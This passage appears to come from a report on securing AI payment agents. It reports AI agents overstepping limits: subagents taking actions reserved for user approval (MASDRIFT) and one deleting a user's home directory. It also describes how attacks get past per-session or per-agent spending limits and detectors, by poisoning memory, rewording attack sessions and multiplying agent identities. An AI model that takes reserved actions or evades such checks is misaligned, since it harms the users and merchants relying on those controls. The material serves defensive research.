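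Memory is the hardest of these to judge, because small changes can add up without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps notes between sessions. The study scored changes to the agent's notes for signs that it would ask less often, use more powerful tools or act more independently. An important file can score up to 9, and the total is the sum across all changed files. Ordinary conversations averaged 3.9 to 6.7, depending on the model, and the same conversations with one injected message averaged 3.7 to 7.1, so a hostile message often made little difference. Conversations based on real chat logs scored lower, but still above zero.

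The score measures what the agent wrote down, not any harm that followed. In the merchant's case, a note such as "prefers quick payments, don't ask about regular suppliers" can't change a rule in an admission check that runs outside the model, but it can affect whether the merchant is asked if the model makes that decision.

Xu and colleagues reduced the scores to almost zero by having three other models review each change to the notes and undo risky ones. But the reviewers also undid roughly half or more of the harmless changes. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about each doubtful change instead, which would preserve more of the useful notes but interrupt the user more often.

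### Renewal

However a permission is shortened, someone has to renew it. Suppose the merchant's 200 monthly invoices come from 40 suppliers. Approving each payment takes 200 prompts a month, and approving each supplier monthly takes 40. Permanent approvals need no prompts after the first, but they let the June payment through. People also tend to give prompts less attention when there are more of them.

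Automatic renewal avoids repeated approval prompts, but it can also let a permission outlast its task. If the software extends a supplier's approval every month at the agent's request, a payment in June succeeds just as it would have under a permanent rule. The log is then misleading because it shows a recent renewal that nobody reviewed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the facts that justified an approval and asking for approval again if any of them changes. They leave open how to choose those facts for different tools, but the choice is fairly easy for payments to suppliers. The merchant's approval could remain valid as long as the account in the register is the same, the invoice matches an open order and the amount is within the usual range, so routine invoices would need no prompt. The June invoice matches no order, so it would go to the merchant with that reason attached.

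This works only if the agent can't create the orders itself and the merchant records orders made by phone. An agent that runs overnight also needs a rule for what to do when nobody can answer. Paying an invoice due in 30 days can usually wait until morning, but a scheduled job that keeps a website running may not be able to wait, and its owner will be tempted to give it a permission that never expires.

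## Harm spread over many sessions or agents

A check can miss overspending if its record of past payments covers only one session or one agent. Suppose the merchant's check enforces the daily limit of 5,000 euros with a separate counter for each session. In the morning the agent pays a 4,200-euro invoice and the session ends. The afternoon session starts from zero, so the check would allow another 5,000 euros. A separate counter for each agent keeps its total between sessions, but three copies of the invoice agent can still pay out 15,000 euros in a day without any counter passing its limit.

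Each counter is accurate for its own state key. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Adding checks between the agents doesn't help, because no agent has the total spending. A single ledger helps, and so do quotas set in advance, as with several gateways.

Information, like money, can cross the boundary between sessions. On Monday the merchant's agent reads the fraudulent email and copies the new account number into its supplier notes. On Thursday another session reads the notes and proposes the payment. A system that traces values only within a session would trace the number to the merchant's own notes and, if its policy trusts those notes, allow the payment. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that files, databases and memory stores can carry values between sessions, often with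 no record of where the values came from.

### Searching across sessions for an attack

Azarafrooz released a benchmark in April 2026 to measure how well detectors find such attacks. It has 54 artificial scenarios, each of which gives an agent a role, such as customer support, and a policy for that role. In 26 scenarios, each with a different type of attack, an attacker spreads the attack over several sessions among ordinary work. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by a request to approve one more item. The benchmark has about 1,100 sessions, and only 109 messages carry part of an attack.

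Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The session judge reads each session separately and raises an alarm if any of them breaks the policy.
- The full-log reader receives every message from all the sessions at once, in order.
- The short-memory reader receives only 50 entries, which a ranking program selects as the most unusual.

The session judge caught every attack in the original scenarios, so detecting them did not require looking across sessions. Azarafrooz therefore made a second version of the scenarios, in which another model reworded the sessions that the judge had flagged. After the rewording, the judge flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attacks.

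| Detector | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Short-memory reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The short-memory reader did best on the 26 reworded attacks. Most of its lead over the full-log reader came from the 14 attacks that a single session revealed, where it found 13 and the full-log reader found eight. The full log contained the incriminating session each time, but surrounded by harmless messages. The short-memory reader was not much better at connecting sessions. Of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, it found six and the full-log reader found five. Five of the 26 attacks were missed by all three detectors.

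With so few scenarios, the differences between detectors could easily be due to chance, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat them as directional. All the models came from one company, and nobody had tuned the prompts.

Long histories also take a lot of computation to read. The full-log reader used about 2.8 million tokens (fragments of words) to read all 54 scenarios once. The longest log filled only 14.8% of what the model can take in, so the reader did not miss attacks for lack of room. But if it had kept all the scenarios in one growing log, it would have run out of room about a third of the way through. The short memory limits each reading to 50 entries, but their order keeps changing, and on average only 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next. A model can reuse its earlier processing only up to the first change, so it has to process the rest again.

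The full-log reader also produced its result after the last message, when a payment would already have gone out. For the merchant, a detector like this is better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding whether to allow each call.

### Two approved payments per agent

Fernandez tested what happens to ACP's limits when several agents share the work. Each agent requested identical transfers from the same account, with the repetition thresholds set low. ACP approved an agent's first two requests, sent the third to a person and refused the fourth. Because it counted each agent separately, N agents received

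approved transfers = 2N

before ACP had stopped them all. One agent got two approvals and five agents got ten, whether they took turns or went one after another. If each transfer is 420 euros, twelve agents can move 12 × 2 × 420 = 10,080 euros without a person's approval, about twice the merchant's daily limit.

Fernandez presents this result as a safeguard, correctly noting that agents gain nothing extra by coordinating and that the total grows only in proportion to their number. However, the total is bounded only if the number of agents is capped.

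An earlier test used up to 1,000 agents, each requesting ten forbidden transfers. ACP refused each agent's first three requests and then blocked the rest. No money moved, although Fernandez describes the 3,000 requests that 1,000 agents made before being blocked as high-risk actions that an attacker can execute. The number of agents matters more when a model judges each request and occasionally approves a bad one, because 1,000 agents then get 3,000 chances, while a single agent would get three.

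### What a new identity costs

A per-agent limit restrains someone only if another identity costs more than the extra allowance is worth. ACP's identifiers come from public keys, and a computer can generate a new key almost instantly. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a shared knowledge base for agents, puts the cost of an additional agent near zero. It recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators for registration.

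The problem is older than AI agents. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Douceur's result that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't stop one party from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. It also cites Friedman and Resnick, who showed that when new names are easy to get, everyone has to distrust all newcomers, even honest ones.

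Within one business, the owner can be that authority. The owner registers each agent, and the check rejects requests from unregistered agents. The agents must not be able to register new ones, or a supervising agent could start ten workers and give each a fresh allowance.

If the supervisor does need to start workers, their allowances should come out of its own, as in Schrock's procedure. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, splits budgets this way. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a supervisor could have gained 100 by handing over minus 100. The developers have since fixed this. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), Zhu and Wang extend the idea to workers that crash, repeat a message or lose their connection. Their system reserves the money before a worker acts, and the total stayed within the budget in all the failures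 they tested.

Nobody plays the merchant's role in an open market where agents pay strangers. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that agents that appear separate are in fact separate. Methods for proving that a user is a unique human don't work for agents, because anyone can copy one.

One response is to limit payments by how much trust the payer has extended instead of relying on the number of identities, as *AgentValve* does (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Suppose the merchant extends 500 euros of trust to a marketplace, and a criminal there invents thousands of sellers. Payments to all of them draw on the same 500 euros, so more sellers don't increase the possible loss. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. But an honest new seller whom nobody trusts yet can't get paid this way.

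### Counting by account, user or company

The merchant can also keep the identities and add up requests under a broader key.

| Count by | Activity it combines | Who may be stopped by mistake | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | All agents that pay from it | Every agent that uses the account | All payments from the account |
| Responsible user | That person's agents and sessions | People who do a lot of similar work | One person's activity over months |
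| Company | All its staff and agents | Everyone, after one agent's mistake | The whole company's activity |

Fernandez proposes counting refusals by resource:

refusals for the account = refusals of agent 1 + refusals of agent 2 + …

When the sum gets too high, ACP would temporarily block all agents from using the account. This would catch an attack that spreads its attempts over many agents, but three refusals caused by one misled agent could also stop the payroll agent from paying wages. Fernandez warns of false alarms in busy systems and leaves the feature to a later version.

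A spending limit doesn't have this problem, because it restricts the total paid from the account. The bank already has the payment records, so counting the payments reduces privacy very little. The count would miss payments from a second account at another bank, which the merchant would have to include separately.

Counting by user can connect sessions that share no account or file. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses it to detect people who spread a harmful project over many conversations with an AI service. Experts first list the components of each kind of harmful project. After every session, a model marks which components the AI has produced, and the system adds them to the user's permanent list. It raises an alarm when the list covers enough of any one project.

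On 336 test cases, a detector that examined each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75.0%. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, close to the session detector's 96.2%. A detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages across sessions found 72.0%, so most of the gain came simply from looking across sessions.

Magnet never removes a component from a user's list, so later harmless sessions can't hide earlier components. However, someone with a legitimate reason to produce such components, such as a security tester, may collect enough over the years to trigger an alarm. The list holds less information than full transcripts, but a record that someone has assembled most of a fraud is still sensitive. Isak and Dressman also assume that each attacker uses a single account. They suggest linking accounts by payment card, device or internet address, which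 would require collecting more personal data and might merge the records of people who share an office.

To count by user, the system has to trace each agent's actions to an accountable person. In Muruaga's APC, the record carried along a chain of agents starts with the user. It includes ceilings on costs, irreversible effects and other risks, which can only fall from one agent to the next. But APC sets these ceilings at the start of each session, so a later session gets new ones unless another system keeps the person's total. Tracing actions to a person can also put the blame on the wrong person. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to attempt three bad payments, the refusals count against the bookkeeper who started the session.

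### When restrictions don't survive a handover

Agents can exceed what a user allowed even when nobody attacks them. In July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests how often a user's restrictions get lost as agents pass work to one another.

Their benchmark, published in August, has 600 office tasks. Each asks for some work and reserves other actions for the user's approval. One task, close to the merchant's, is to check the pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but send nothing until the user approves. The agents have the tools for both the requested work and the reserved actions, and the tasks contain no injected text to push them to overstep. The table gives averages for five models.

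| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisor and workers, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Supervisors helped the agents finish more work, but they often left out the restriction when they restated the task for each worker. More than 70% of these omissions happened at the first handover. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and made more tool calls, so the increase may not be due to depth alone. The number of agents doesn't explain it, though, because networks of eight equal agents rarely took reserved actions.

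When GPT-5.6 Sol both supervised and did the work, restrictions often got lost, but agents took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 24.9% when Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, and about 9% when Nano filled every role. Testing a model alone would not have revealed this problem. A company that saves money by putting a strong model in charge of cheap ones may therefore see agents take reserved actions more often than if it used the cheap model throughout.

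Xu and colleagues compared two defenses. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a rule for each tool: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. They differ in where the rules go:

- With source anchoring, the rules stay outside the group of agents, and a monitor compares every call with them.
- With chain propagation, the rules travel with the task. Each agent can only keep or narrow them, as with an attenuated token.

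| Result across six model combinations | Source anchoring | Chain propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions taken | Fewer in every combination | None |
| Required calls blocked, worst case | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Change in task completion, worst case | 4.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Chain propagation stopped every reserved action, but it also stopped much of the work the user had asked for. The supervising agents could not predict what their workers would need, so they narrowed the rules too far. For the merchant, a supervisor might remove permission to read old invoices, and the worker that checks for duplicate bills would then fail. The rule against widening permissions worked as designed, but it did not prevent supervisors from removing permissions that workers needed.

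Source anchoring gave a better balance. Its remaining violations are hard to interpret because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation. A real user might have refused some. The method depends on a model reading the original request correctly and on the monitor seeing that request, which may contain private details.

### Agents that share no record

Suppose a criminal sends the same false invoice for 420 euros to 200 merchants, and all their agents pay it. The criminal gets 84,000 euros, but each merchant's records show only one small payment to a new account. No merchant could find the pattern by counting its own payments better, because it has no record of the other 199.

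ACP deliberately keeps each organization's record separate, so one company can't see another's decisions, and those decisions don't affect its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when hostile instructions spread between companies' agents, each company notices only what looks like a small local anomaly. They cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours.

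Reid and colleagues suggest that companies sharing a platform agree to report what their agents do, so that the operator can look for patterns. The agreement has to make reporting compulsory because companies profit from some harms, such as when their sales agents keep prices high by matching one another. The operator also learns from these reports whom each company buys from and how much it pays.

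Cryptographic certificates can reduce how much information must be disclosed. For example, a company could prove that it has enough funds without revealing its balance. But a proof that each merchant stayed within its own limit doesn't show the total across 200 merchants, so someone still has to add up the payments.

Source anchoring is also harder across companies. If the merchant's agent hands part of a job to a shipping company's agent, the shipping company has to either consult the merchant's monitor before acting or receive a copy of the merchant's request. Sending rules with the task avoids that dependence, but the receiving company has to enforce them, and they may be too narrow for the work.

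For the false invoices, the bank that holds the criminal's account is best placed to detect the pattern, because all 200 payments arrive there. It can count them by recipient without any merchant disclosing its other business. Spreading the payments over several accounts would make them harder to connect, although opening a bank account usually takes more effort than creating an agent identity. The bank would also get false alarms, because when a large supplier changes banks, hundreds of customers may make their first payments to its new account in the same week. To distinguish that from fraud, the bank has to check who owns the account.
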